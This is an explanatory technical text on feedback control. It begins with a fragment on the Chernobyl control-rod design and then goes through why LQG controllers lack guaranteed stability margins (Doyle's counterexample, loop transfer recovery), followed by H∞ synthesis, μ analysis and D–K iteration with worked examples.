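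The main reason for that withdrawal was the design of the rods. Each had a section of graphite below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite displaced water from the bottom of the core, which strengthened the reaction there before the absorber arrived. Engineers had discovered the effect at another plant in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them. The rods also took 18 seconds to insert fully.

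These corrections weaken Stein's account of the operators but strengthen his argument about control. The actuator was slow and initially acted in the wrong direction, much like a plant with a right-half-plane zero. This combination is especially dangerous in an unstable plant, because the unstable mode keeps growing while the controller pushes it the wrong way.

Experts still disagree about what started the final rise in power. Nuclear Engineering International describes one view that the cooling pumps slowed and let the water boil, and another that the shutdown itself set off the rise through the graphite. The IAEA group thought the shutdown may have been decisive, but noted that several other design faults could have caused a nearly identical accident. Stein's estimate of the unstable pole implies that the power doubled in less than half a second, so rods that needed 18 seconds were far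 too slow whichever view is correct.

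## Why do optimal LQG controllers have no guaranteed safety margin?

The X-29 had thin margins because of its instability and hardware, and no controller could have given it much better ones. A loop can also have thin margins because of the method used to design its controller. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle published an example in which LQG, the leading optimal design method of the time, produces an almost unstable loop. An ordinary PID controller (PI control with a third term for the error's rate of change) gives the same plant large gain and phase margins, so the thin margins come from the LQG design rather than the plant.

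A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller is designed for a linear plant model, a cost that is a sum of squares, and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. It minimises the average cost, which is an H2 norm, but the calculation does not limit the peak of the sensitivity function S.

### A regulator and an estimator

Engineers describe the plant by its state, x, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds that determines how the plant will respond to future inputs. The model is

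dx/dt = Ax + Bu + w, y = Cx + v,

where u is the control signal, w the disturbances, y the sensor reading and v the sensor noise. A, B and C are matrices of known constants.

The first half of the design is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. It assumes that the controller can measure the whole state x, and it chooses the control input u to minimise the integral over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The designer sets the weights Q and R to determine how heavily to penalise deviations of the state and control effort, respectively. The optimal controller is u = −Kx, and software finds the gain K by solving the Riccati equation, a quadratic matrix equation.

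For a plant with one state, dx/dt = px + u, and the cost qx² + u², the Riccati equation reduces to K² = 2pK + q. Its positive solution is K = p + √(p² + q). When q is close to zero, the cost is almost entirely control effort, and an unstable plant gets a K close to 2p, which moves its pole from p to about −p. *Control System Design*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström from Lund University, gives the general rule that stabilizing a plant with the least effort moves every unstable pole to its mirror image across the imaginary axis.

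Real sensors measure only part of the state, and they add noise. The second half of the design, the Kalman filter, therefore computes an estimate x̂ of the state. It simulates the model alongside the real plant and corrects the simulation when the sensor readings differ from it:

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + W(y − Cx̂).

Increasing the filter gain W makes the estimate depend more on the sensors and less on the model, which also lets in more sensor noise. The Kalman filter uses the W that minimizes the estimate's mean-square error for the assumed noise. In the one-state plant, with disturbances of intensity σ and sensor noise of intensity 1, this gain is W = p + √(p² + σ). This is the LQR formula with σ in place of q. The two problems are mathematically dual, so every result about one has a counterpart for the other.

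The LQG controller applies the LQR gain to the estimate, u = −Kx̂. This combination is optimal even though the designer computes K and W separately, a result known as the separation principle. It also stabilises the plant if the model is exact. Bernhardsson and Åström write that the method is popular because it is automatic, works for plants with many inputs and outputs, and shows the best possible performance. Engineers used it in the space programme and in aircraft design, where good models were often available.

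### Why LQR has large margins

LQR has a property that LQG lacks. In the one-state plant, the loop transfer function is L = K/(s − p), so

1 + L = (s + √(p² + q))/(s − p).

At a real frequency ω, this gives

|1 + L(jω)|² = (ω² + p² + q)/(ω² + p²) ≥ 1.

The Nyquist plot therefore never enters the circle of radius 1 around −1, and the loop does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. For a single input with effort weight r, the same inequality, |1 + L| ≥ 1, holds with any number of states, because the Riccati equation implies that r|1 + L|² equals r plus a nonnegative term. Kalman proved in 1964 that the converse also holds, so a stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when |1 + L| is at least 1 at all frequencies.

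The margins follow from the circle. The peak M of |S| is at most 1, so the bound GM ≥ M/(M − 1) becomes infinite and the phase margin is at least 2·arcsin(1/2), or 60 degrees. The circle also covers the real axis from −2 to 0. Any crossing that the loop needs for stability must lie to the left of −2, so an LQR loop tolerates any gain above half its nominal value. No better guarantee is possible, because the one-state plant with q near zero reaches both limits. It has K = 2p and a phase margin of exactly 60 degrees, and it becomes unstable when K falls to p.

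Aircraft and submarines have several control inputs, whose gains can all change at once. P. K. Wong, a master's student at MIT, extended the gain margins to this case in 1975. Safonov and Athans did the same for the 60-degree phase margin in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (1977), and showed that LQR also tolerates many nonlinear and time-varying changes in the plant.

According to *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980), however, the margins hold in every channel only if R is diagonal, which means that the cost contains no products of different inputs. The paper gives an example with a non-diagonal R in which the LQR controller's gain margin can be arbitrarily small.

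Bernhardsson and Åström ask their students to explain how a loop that never amplifies disturbances can be consistent with Bode's integral. It can because L falls only as K/s, which lowers the integral by πK/2, as in the loop 9/(s + 1). For the one-state plant, the integral equals π(p − √(p² + q))/2, which is never positive. Lehtomaki and colleagues note that a physical loop, which falls faster, must come closer to −1 than the ideal LQR loop does.

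### Why the margins disappear with a filter

These results encouraged engineers to trust optimal design. By duality, the Kalman filter also has margins. Its estimation error stays bounded under similarly large changes in the filter's internal loop. Since an LQG controller combines two robust parts, many engineers expected someone to eventually prove margins for the whole controller.

Early applications were less encouraging. *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) describes a study of an LQG controller for the Trident submarine in which the simulated vessel unexpectedly surfaced in moderately rough seas. Another study, of the F-8C Crusader fighter, recommended pragmatic changes to purely theoretical designs. Lehtomaki and colleagues report that the Trident's depth-control loop became unstable when one of two actuators reached its limit. An actuator at its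 limit responds less to further commands, which acts like a loss of gain, and even LQR guarantees stability only down to half the nominal gain.

In 1971 Howard Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran warned that optimal control ignored the essential requirement of an adequate margin when several loop gains change in any combination. By 1975, according to Safonov and Fan, most doctoral students in control no longer studied the classical methods that dealt with margins.

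Lehtomaki and colleagues explain that the LQR margins still hold at a point inside the LQG controller, between the regulator and the filter. But engineers need the margins where the controller connects to the hardware, because the hardware differs from the model. The margins are guaranteed there only if the filter's model changes with the real plant, and in practice nobody updates that model when an actuator weakens.

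The equations show the effect directly. Suppose that the real actuator multiplies every command by m, while the filter assumes m = 1. Leaving out the noise, the estimation error e = x − x̂ obeys

de/dt = (A − WC)e + (m − 1)Bu.

If m = 1, the last term vanishes and the estimation error dies out regardless of what the controller does, which is why engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately. If m differs from 1, every control action disturbs the estimate, and the next control action depends on that estimate. This creates a second feedback path that neither design accounts for.

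In the one-state plant the damage is limited. The LQG loop is stable whenever

m > 1 − (K − p)(W − p)/(KW).

For an unstable plant, K and W are both at least 2p, so the right side is at most 3/4. The loop therefore always stays stable under any increase in gain and under a loss of up to 25 per cent, half of what LQR tolerates. With q and σ near zero, its phase margin is 24 degrees instead of LQR's 60. Plants with two states don't have even this guarantee.

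### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle's plant has two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

The disturbance w has intensity σ and acts equally on both states. The sensor measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1. The controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The transfer function from the control input u to the measurement y is 1/(s − 1)², so the plant has two unstable poles at s = 1 and no zeros.

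The regulator is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ) for both states.

Now let the real actuator multiply every command by m. The poles of the closed loop are the roots of a polynomial of degree four, and a stable loop needs all its coefficients to be positive. Only the last two depend on m, which gives two conditions:

1 + (1 − m)df > 0
d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

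The first condition limits how far the gain can rise and the second how far it can fall:

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

If q = σ = 60, then f and d are both 2 + √64 = 10, and df is 100. The first condition then requires m to be below 1.01, so an actuator 1 per cent stronger than modelled puts the loop on the edge of instability. If the actuator is 2 per cent stronger, a small offset doubles about every 16 seconds.

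The second condition puts the lower limit at 0.92. Positive coefficients are necessary but not sufficient for stability, so the true range of stable gains can be narrower. The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, which is both necessary and sufficient, raises the lower limit to 0.93 and leaves the upper limit at 1.01. If both states were measured, the LQR controller for the same cost function would keep the system stable at any gain above 0.2.

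The next table repeats the calculation for other values of q and σ, using the full criterion:

| q = σ | f = d | Gains that LQG tolerates | Gains that LQR tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 4 | 0.924 to 1.0625 | above 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.915 to 1.04 | above 0.4 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.930 to 1.01 | above 0.2 |
| 320 | 20 | 0.957 to 1.0025 | above 0.1 |
| 9,600 | 100 | 0.990 to 1.0001 | above 0.02 |

A larger q gives tighter control, and a larger σ makes the filter react faster. Engineers of the time often made both changes, believing they would make a loop less sensitive. In this example, the changes shrink the upper gain margin towards 1, which is no margin, while the tolerance of the LQR controller grows. Since f and d are never below 4, df is at least 16, so no choice of q and σ gives an upper gain margin above 1.0625, whereas designers typically require 2.

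The controller is fragile because the cost and the noise model put little weight on slow errors. Apart from the noise, x₁ + x₂ is the rate of change of x₁, so the cost penalises movement of x₁ but not a constant offset. An offset adds only the control effort needed to hold it, which matters little when q is large. The disturbance w also has no effect on y at zero frequency. The optimal controller amplifies slow errors instead of suppressing them. At zero frequency the loop transfer function is −df/(1 + df), which is −0.99 for df = 100. The Nyquist plot therefore starts a hundredth away from −1, and the loop amplifies a constant disturbance at the output by a factor of 101.

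### When the plant is to blame and when the method is

The limits that apply to every controller don't explain this result. Doyle's plant has no right-half-plane zero and no delay, so a controller with enough bandwidth could spread the area that Bode's integral requires over a wide range of frequencies and keep the peak of |S| low.

The LQG controller, however, has a right-half-plane zero. Its numerator is df(2s − 1), so the zero is at 1/2 for every q and σ. The bound on M from the rear-steered bicycle has one factor of (z + p)/|z − p| for each unstable pole, and the factors multiply. Here the two factors are each 1.5/0.5 = 3, so the peak of |S| is at least 9. The optimisation has in effect added to an easy plant the kind of limit that makes other plants hard to control.

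MIT OpenCourseWare's *LQG Robustness* (2008) includes an example where more of the fragility comes from the plant. As in the example from Seron and colleagues, a cart balances a pendulum and the only sensor measures the cart's position. An LQG design stabilises the model but fails when the gain is slightly higher or lower. The plant has an unstable pole at about 5.6 and a right-half-plane zero at about 5, so the peak of |S| is at least 17 whatever controller the engineer uses. The LQG controller also has an unstable pole, at 23, which raises the bound to about 27. A different controller might improve on this somewhat, but the real remedy is again a different sensor.

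The LQG method is at fault in an aircraft example that Bernhardsson and Åström take from a well-known textbook by Brian Anderson and John Moore. Wind gusts excite two resonances in the aircraft, at 1.6 and 21 rad/s, and a controller is meant to damp them using two accelerometers. An initial LQG design left too much vibration near the lower resonance. The textbook's second design penalised the states of that resonance more heavily and removed most of the vibration.

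Bernhardsson and Åström then checked the margins of the second design. The peak of |S| was about 20, and a 5 per cent change in gain made the loop unstable. The aircraft was stable without this controller, so switching it off would have given an infinite margin but left the vibration uncorrected. The designers were experts in LQG, but nothing in the calculation had shown them that the margins were so small.

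### Repairing the filter

*Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) introduced a repair now called loop transfer recovery. The designer keeps the LQR gain and adds fictitious noise to the filter's model, as if random pushes entered the plant along with the control signal. The stronger this noise, the faster the filter corrects for any unexplained push at the input, including one caused by an error in the actuator's gain. As the noise grows without limit, the loop transfer function at the plant's input approaches that of the LQR loop, and the LQR margins return.

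In Doyle's plant, the effect of increasing σ depends on where the noise w enters. Increasing σ reduces the margins when w pushes both states equally, but restores them when w enters only the second equation, where u acts. The table compares these designs, all with q = 1, and includes a PID controller tuned by a standard rule.

| Controller | Gains it tolerates | Phase margin | Longest extra delay |
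|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | above 0.47 | 62° | 0.27 s |
| LQG, Doyle's noise, σ = 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9° | 0.13 s |
| LQG, noise at the input, σ = 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 9° | 0.13 s |
| LQG, noise at the input, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 to 6.05 | 51° | 0.25 s |
| LQG, noise at the input, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 to 167 | 61° | 0.27 s |
| PID | above 0.33 | 46° | 0.08 s |

The recovered controller uses the same sensor and filter structure as the fragile one, and only the numbers in the filter differ. With σ = 10⁶, the controller's right-half-plane zero moves from 0.5 to about 0.04, and the lower bound on the peak of |S| drops from 9 to 1.2.

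The PID controller tolerates large gain errors too, and unlike the LQG designs it removes constant disturbances completely. It is also much faster. Its loop gain falls to 1 at about 10 rad/s, compared with 1.2 rad/s for the fragile LQG design, so it tolerates less extra delay. It would suit this plant only if the hardware were reliable well above 10 rad/s.

Recovery gives up the optimality of the filter. If the real noise is the one in Doyle's model with σ = 1, the best possible estimate of x₁ has a root-mean-square error of 2.1. The filter designed for input noise with σ = 10⁶ has an error of 6.0 with the same real noise because it follows the sensor so closely, with a gain on the second state of about 1,050 instead of 4.2. The separation principle no longer makes the combined filter and regulator optimal for the real noise, so the nominal cost rises.

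The method has other limits:

- The plant must have no right-half-plane zeros, a condition that *Loop Transfer Recovery*, a chapter of course notes, also gives. In the limit the controller inverts the plant, and inverting such a zero would create an unstable pole that the controller then tries to cancel.
- Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that the designer can recover the margins at the plant's input or at its output, but not necessarily at both.
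- The LQR loop falls only as 1/s. Bernhardsson and Åström note that if the plant itself falls faster, the controller needs a high gain at high frequencies to imitate it. This amplifies sensor noise and relies on the model where it is least accurate.

A designer can stop short of the limit. In the table, σ = 10⁶ already gives ample margins, and raising σ to 10¹² adds only 10 degrees of phase margin.

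How much of LQG's bad reputation is due to careless tuning remained in dispute. Skogestad and Postlethwaite's textbook contains an LQG design that performs poorly on a plant with a right-half-plane zero at 0.5. *You are not fair with LQG!*, a web page accompanying the book, describes a challenge from Carl-Fredrik Lindberg of Uppsala University, whose own LQG design for the plant responded well. The page at first conceded the point and added that a good engineer can probably make any method work on a plant with one input and one output.

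A correction followed in 2005. Lindberg had improved only how the controller handled commands. The feedback part was identical to the one in the book, so the controller's robustness and response to disturbances were as poor as before. The simulated response to a command looked better, but the loop's distance from −1 had not changed. Lehtomaki and colleagues had warned in 1980 that LQG designs with small margins can look quite reasonable in plots of their response over time. Their example was a published design whose phase margin was below 10 degrees.

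### What the LQR guarantee was worth

Doyle later dismissed the LQR margins as well. In *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) gave a short history of the dispute, writing that the guarantees "were of no practical value" and calling the whole idea of guaranteed margins "a bit silly".

His own plant shows why. Suppose the controller measures both states and the designer raises q from 1 to a million. The lower limit on the gain falls from 0.47 to 0.002, and the phase margin rises from 62 to almost 90 degrees. By the traditional measures, the loop has become extremely robust. But it now acts at about 1,000 rad/s instead of 4, and the extra delay it tolerates has shrunk from 0.27 seconds to 0.0016, so a slow actuator or computer would make it unstable.

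Lehtomaki and colleagues, who derived many of the guarantees, make the same point about excessive gain. At frequencies where the engineer knows nothing about the plant's phase, a loop would need a phase margin of 180 degrees to be safe. No LQR controller offers that, so the loop gain there must be below 1. The guarantee is weaker still for digital controllers, which work from samples and approach the LQR margins only as the sampling rate increases, as Postlethwaite (2000) explains in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*.

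The LQR margins may still have some practical value. Engineers who use loop transfer recovery try to approximate the LQR loop because its Nyquist plot stays far from −1, and the method works well if the hardware can support the loop's bandwidth. In that case the margins are a useful design target, although they don't prove that the finished loop is safe.

Optimal control of this kind remains in wide use, mostly within model predictive control. A model predictive controller computes the best sequence of future actions, applies the first, then repeats the process with new measurements. It amounts to LQR when the cost is quadratic, the horizon is long enough and the actuators and states have no limits. Most stability proofs for model predictive control assume that the controller measures the full state. In practice it usually works from an estimate, as LQG does, so those proofs don't rule out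 Doyle's problem.

Reports of such trouble are still rare, and nobody has fully explained why. One likely reason is that engineers choose sensible weights and noise models, whereas Doyle's disturbance, which pushes both states in exactly the same way, is unusual. But the second row of LQG results in the table suggests that this is not the whole explanation, since more ordinary noise at the input gives equally poor margins when σ = 1. Many industrial plants are also stable and slow, and a cautious controller for such a plant has large margins almost regardless of the design method. Lehtomaki and colleagues mention LQG loops with better margins than the corresponding LQR loops. MIT OpenCourseWare advises checking every design, because poor robustness is common enough to look for but not always present.

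LQG's lack of a guaranteed margin is a property of the method and does not determine whether a robust controller exists for a given plant. No robust controller exists for the pendulum whose only sensor measures the cart, but Doyle's plant can be controlled robustly with a different noise model or a PID controller. The workshop slides *40 years of robust control* (Doyle, 2014) make the same distinction. No method can guarantee margins for all plants, because the achievable margins depend on the plant, but LQG "can be gratuitously fragile". An engineer who wants a particular margin has to include it in the design problem, and H∞ methods were developed in the 1980s largely to make that possible.

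## What does it take to guarantee performance for every system in a set?

H∞ methods include model error in the design problem, which LQG does not. The engineer specifies how large the error can be at each frequency and how well the loop must perform, then looks for one controller that meets the performance requirement for every plant within the error limits.

### Model error as a bounded unknown

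The usual description multiplies the model P by an uncertain factor:

P̃ = (1 + W₂Δ)P, with |Δ(jω)| ≤ 1 at every frequency.

P̃ is the real plant, and Δ is an unknown stable system whose gain never exceeds 1. The weight W₂ gives the model's largest relative error at each frequency. Where |W₂| is 0.2, the real response can differ from the model's by up to 20 per cent, in gain, phase or both, so its possible values fill a disc around the model's value. Engineers can choose W₂ by measuring the plant's frequency response several times and drawing a curve above the largest deviation.

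Vasconcelos, Athans and colleagues (2008), in *Stability- and performance-robustness tradeoffs*, designed controllers for three carts joined by springs, with an unknown delay of up to 0.03 seconds in each actuator. A delay τ multiplies the plant by e^(−jωτ), so the relative error is e^(−jωτ) − 1, whose size is small for slow signals and reaches 2 for fast ones. They represented this error as the weight 2.1s/(s + 40) times Δ, where Δ can be any stable system with a gain of at most 1. The weight reaches 50 per cent at about 10 rad/s and 100 per cent at about 22 rad/s. Because Δ is so general, the resulting set contains far more than delays.

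### The small-gain test

Suppose that the controller stabilises the model. With the real plant, the loop transfer function becomes (1 + W₂Δ)L, and

1 + (1 + W₂Δ)L = (1 + L)(1 + W₂ΔT).

The factor 1 + L is never zero at a real frequency because the nominal loop is stable, so the model error can bring the loop to the edge of instability only by making W₂ΔT equal to −1 at some frequency. No allowed Δ can do this if |W₂T| is below 1 everywhere. If |W₂T| reaches 1 at some frequency, some allowed Δ has the required size and phase. The loop is therefore stable for every plant in the set exactly when |W₂T| < 1 at every frequency.

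This is a case of the small-gain theorem. Two stable systems connected in a loop stay stable if the product of their largest gains is below 1, because every signal then shrinks on each trip around the loop. Here the two systems are Δ and W₂T. According to Doyle, engineers in the 1960s used the theorem only as a sufficient condition. Robust control added that the condition is also necessary for the loop to be stable with every Δ up to a given size. Any conservatism in this test therefore comes from using a set larger than the real uncertainty.

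The loop L = 10/s, which tolerates an extra delay of 0.157 seconds, illustrates this loss. The weight 2.1s/(s + 1/τ) covers all delays up to τ almost exactly, and T is 10/(s + 10). The peak of |W₂T| is then 21/(10 + 1/τ), which is below 1 only if τ is less than 0.091 seconds. The test therefore certifies only 58 per cent of the delay that the loop tolerates, because the discs include systems more harmful than a delay.

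### Guaranteeing performance as well as stability

A performance requirement has the form |W₁S| < 1. Where W₁ is 10, for example, the loop must reduce disturbances to less than a tenth of their size. With the real plant, the sensitivity function becomes S/(1 + W₂ΔT). The most harmful Δ shrinks the denominator to 1 − |W₂T|, so the worst sensitivity is |S|/(1 − |W₂T|). Multiplying this by |W₁| and requiring the result to be below 1 gives the robust-performance test:

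|W₁S| + |W₂T| < 1 at every frequency.

*Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, describes the test graphically. At each frequency, one disc of radius |W₁| is centered on −1 and another of radius |W₂L| is centered on L(jω). The second disc contains every value that the real loop can take at that frequency. The loop passes the test if the two discs never touch.

At some frequencies no controller can pass. Since S + T = 1, |T| is at least 1 − |S|. Where both weights are 1 or more,

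|W₁S| + |W₂T| ≥ |S| + |T| ≥ 1,

whatever the controller. There is a simple physical reason. If the model can be 100 per cent wrong at some frequency, the set includes a plant that does not respond at all at that frequency, and no controller can reduce a disturbance through a plant that doesn't respond. For the carts, this rules out any guaranteed reduction above 22 rad/s. The limit applies to every controller, but a more accurate model would raise the frequency at which it begins.

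Where the model error is below 100 per cent, the designer can guarantee performance by aiming for more than the requirement. Let W₁ = 10 and let w be the size of W₂ at one frequency. Replacing |T| with its smallest possible value, 1 − |S|, turns the test into

10|S| + w(1 − |S|) < 1, so |S| < (1 − w)/(10 − w).

The nominal loop must therefore reduce disturbances by more than these factors to guarantee a tenfold reduction:

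| Model error | Nominal reduction needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 13 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 75% | 37 |
| 90% | 91 |
| 99% | 901 |

When the loop gain L is real and positive, feedback reduces disturbances by a factor of 1 + L, so a tenfold reduction needs a loop gain of 9. If the plant might have only half the modelled gain, the designer must aim for 18, which gives a 19-fold reduction when the model is correct. If the plant might have only a tenth, the designer must aim for 90, which gives a 91-fold reduction. By Bode's integral, this extra reduction means the loop must amplify disturbances more at other frequencies.

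With a good model, the guaranteed performance is only slightly worse than the performance the model predicts. Dahleh and colleagues design a loop for a plant whose model error is 5 per cent at low frequencies, 7 per cent at 1 rad/s and about 100 per cent at 20 rad/s. Their loop, L = 20/(s + 1), reduces errors at 1 rad/s by a factor of 14.9 if the model is correct and by a factor of 13.9 for the worst plant in the set.

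### H∞ synthesis

The robust-performance test applies to a controller that already exists. To design a controller, engineers use H∞ synthesis, which minimises the peak of a chosen closed-loop response. Doyle writes that George Zames introduced H∞ methods in 1981 partly to emphasise plant uncertainty. The first general solution came in 1984, and formulas almost as simple as those of LQG came in 1988.

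For a given number γ, the algorithm determines whether any controller can keep the worst-case gain from disturbances to errors below γ. It solves two Riccati equations, one for a regulator and one for an estimator, as in LQG, but each equation has an extra term that represents the worst possible disturbance. Software repeats the calculation with different values of γ until it finds the lowest achievable one to the desired accuracy.

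A plant with one measured state, dx/dt = px + u + w, needs only the regulator equation:

(1 − 1/γ²)K² = 2pK + q.

For very large γ, the extra term disappears and K is the LQR gain, which is 3 when p = 1 and q = 3. With this K, the worst-case gain from the disturbance w to the combined state error and control effort is 1.73. Lowering γ to 1.2 raises K to 7.8. No value of K can bring the worst-case gain below 1.

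H∞ synthesis gives the best possible result for its own criterion, so if the lowest achievable value is too high, the designer knows that the model, the weights or the hardware must change. But the criterion treats random noise as if an opponent had concentrated it at the loop's weakest frequency. Doyle accepts this because the same norm also handles model errors: "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything."

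H∞ synthesis cannot directly minimise the sum |W₁S| + |W₂T|, but it can minimise the peak of √(|W₁S|² + |W₂T|²), and the sum is at most √2 times as large. For a single loop, a peak below 1/√2 (about 0.71) keeps the sum below 1, which guarantees robust performance. When a plant has several inputs or several separate unknowns, a single overall gain can be a much less accurate test of robust performance.

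### Several unknowns and the structured singular value

Most plants have unknowns in several places, such as a spring's stiffness and the delay in each actuator. Engineers collect them in one matrix, Δ, with each unknown as a separate block on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Everything else, including the controller, goes into a second matrix, M. M and Δ form a feedback loop, which is on the edge of instability when det(I − MΔ) = 0.

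Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define

μ(M) = 1 / min{σ̄(Δ) : det(I − MΔ) = 0}.

Here σ̄(Δ) is the largest singular value of Δ, which is the most it can lengthen a vector, as a factor. The minimum covers only matrices with the given block structure, and μ is zero if none of them makes the determinant zero. If μ is 0.5, the smallest perturbation that destabilizes the loop has size 2. If the engineer scales every unknown to a size of at most 1, the loop is stable for the whole set exactly when μ is below 1 at every frequency.

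Adding a fictitious block to Δ that feeds the errors back into the disturbances turns a performance requirement into a stability requirement. By the small-gain theorem, the gain from disturbances to errors is below 1 exactly when the system would stay stable with any stable block of size up to 1 in that position. *Robust Control*, Wu's lecture slides from Lund University, applies this to a single loop and obtains μ = |W₁S| + |W₂T|, which gives the same test as before.

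#### Upper and lower bounds

The simplest bounds on μ are

ρ(M) ≤ μ(M) ≤ σ̄(M),

where ρ(M) is the size of the largest eigenvalue. The upper bound is exact when Δ can be any matrix at all, and the lower bound when Δ is a single unknown number times the identity matrix. For other structures, the gap between the bounds can be arbitrarily large.

Scaling narrows this gap. Suppose the engineer changes the units of the signals that enter and leave each block. This replaces M with DMD⁻¹, where D contains the conversion factors, but leaves Δ the same because the factors cancel within each block. Changing the units does not affect μ but can change σ̄, so the engineer can search for the units that give the lowest upper bound. Packard and Doyle show that this search is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

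For example, let M have the rows (0.5, 8) and (0.02, 0.4), and let Δ consist of two separate unknowns. Then σ̄(M) is about 8, so the simple bound guarantees stability only for perturbations smaller than 0.12. Changing the units of one channel by a factor of 20 turns the rows into (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4), and σ̄ falls to 0.85. The largest eigenvalue is also 0.85, so μ equals the rescaled σ̄. The loop is stable for the whole set, and the simple bound overestimated μ by a factor of more than nine.

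#### What the structure assumes

Choosing a structure rules out some errors. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025), a set of workshop slides, illustrates this with a plant with two inputs and two outputs. The second input strongly affects the first output, but the first input has no effect on the second output. Each channel has an infinite gain margin and a 90-degree phase margin when the other channel is exactly as modelled.

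If Δ can be any two-by-two matrix, however, a perturbation of only 0.196 makes the loop unstable. This perturbation lets the first control signal leak into the second actuator, which closes a feedback path that the model doesn't have. That path can't form if errors stay within their own channels, and the loop then tolerates errors of up to 100 per cent in both channels at once. NASA leaves the engineer to determine whether the leak is physically possible.

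In a second NASA example, the plant has a lightly damped vibration at 13 rad/s. One controller acts slowly and reduces its gain well below the vibration frequency. The other is twice as fast and includes a notch filter, which cancels the vibration at exactly the modelled frequency. Their phase margins are 55 and 65 degrees, and both gain margins are above 2. But μ analysis shows that the slow controller tolerates errors of 63 per cent in the frequency and damping of the vibration, whereas the notch controller can fail at 3.7 per cent.

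#### How hard μ is to compute

Dahleh and colleagues state that the scaled upper bound is exact for up to three separate complex unknowns. With four or more, it can exceed μ. In the 1990s, researchers proved that computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem. Software therefore calculates an upper bound, which supports the guarantee, and a lower bound, which comes with a perturbation that destabilizes the loop. Proving properties of neural networks involves a similar choice between slow exact methods and faster bounds.

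In practice the bounds are often close. For example, NASA analyses a two-input loop with an uncertain vibration frequency and uncertain actuators. The loop's worst-case peak sensitivity lies between 2.160 and 2.164. The nominal peak is 1.13, so the worst plant in the set nearly doubles the amplification.

### D–K iteration

Designing a controller to minimise μ is called μ-synthesis. It requires a search over the controller, K, and the scalings, D, together. Each search is manageable when the other quantity is fixed, so engineers alternate between them. NASA's *Robust Synthesis With DK Iteration* (2025) gives the following procedure:

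1. Start without scaling (D = I) and solve an ordinary H∞ problem to get a first controller.
2. Keep this controller fixed. At each of many frequencies, find the scaling that gives the lowest upper bound on μ.
3. Fit a stable transfer function D(s) to these separate values, because H∞ software needs a scaling defined at all frequencies.
4. Keep D(s) fixed, include it in the plant and solve the new H∞ problem to get a better controller.
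5. Return to step 2 and continue until the peak of μ stops falling.

NASA applied the method to a flexible rocket with an unstable pole at 1 per second and a bending mode at about 6 rad/s. An H∞ design that ignores uncertainty cancels the bending mode, and it becomes unstable if the square of the bending frequency is off by 4.6 per cent. The engineers therefore designed a new controller to allow for an error of 6 per cent in that value. The first step of the D–K iteration gave a peak μ of 1.107, slightly above the limit of 1, and the fifth gave 0.983. The new controller keeps the rocket stable up to an error of 15 per cent, and the peak sensitivity hardly changes within the specified 6 per cent.

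A simpler controller, tuned by classical methods for a bandwidth of 2 rad/s, tolerates an error of 96 per cent. Minimising μ therefore doesn't produce the most robust loop possible. The aim is to meet the chosen performance specification throughout the chosen set, and stability far outside that set doesn't count towards it.

Sometimes the search ends with the peak of μ still above 1. In another NASA example, five coupled actuators can each be a third stronger or weaker than modelled, and their response times can vary tenfold. Twelve rounds of the search reduce the peak from 22 to 1.91. A result in Wu's slides implies that the controller guarantees a specification 1.91 times looser, for errors up to 52 per cent of the stated size. The controller has 80 internal states, although NASA could reduce it to five with similar performance.

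A result above 1 doesn't prove that the specification is impossible, because D–K iteration isn't guaranteed to find the best controller, or even one that small changes can't improve. The combined search over K and D is not convex, which NASA calls the method's most serious limitation. Packard and Doyle wrote in 1993 that nobody had found a convex method for the problem. The performance lost in a D–K design is therefore only an upper limit on the loss that the specification requires.

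### How the guarantee shrinks as uncertainty grows

The study of the three carts measures this loss for one plant. Two motors push the outer carts, one of which must control the middle cart through a spring. Disturbance forces, mostly slower than 2 rad/s, act on the middle cart and one outer cart. Vasconcelos and colleagues fixed the range of the spring's stiffness and looked for the strictest disturbance specification that a controller could guarantee over the whole range. They then repeated the search for wider ranges:

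| Spring stiffness (N/m) | Guaranteed performance weight | Largest displacement per newton of constant force | RMS position of the middle cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost exactly 1 | 223 | 4.5 mm | 0.0076 |
| 0.75 to 1.25 | 135 | 7.4 mm | 0.0078 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 64 | 16 mm | 0.0104 |
| 0.25 to 1.75 | 23 | 43 mm | 0.0140 |

The third column is the inverse of the second. A 25 per cent uncertainty in the spring reduces the guaranteed weight by 40 per cent, and a 75 per cent uncertainty reduces it by 90 per cent. The root-mean-square (RMS) position under random disturbances, in the last column, less than doubles while the guarantee becomes almost ten times weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their method doesn't optimise the RMS values, so these need not follow a regular trend.

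When the spring was known almost exactly, a 50 per cent uncertainty in the mass of an outer cart lowered the guaranteed weight only from 222 to 204, but an 80 per cent uncertainty lowered it to 62. When the spring was uncertain by 75 per cent, the same uncertainty in the mass lowered the weight from 23 to 15. Engineers who can measure only one parameter more accurately can use such results to choose which one.

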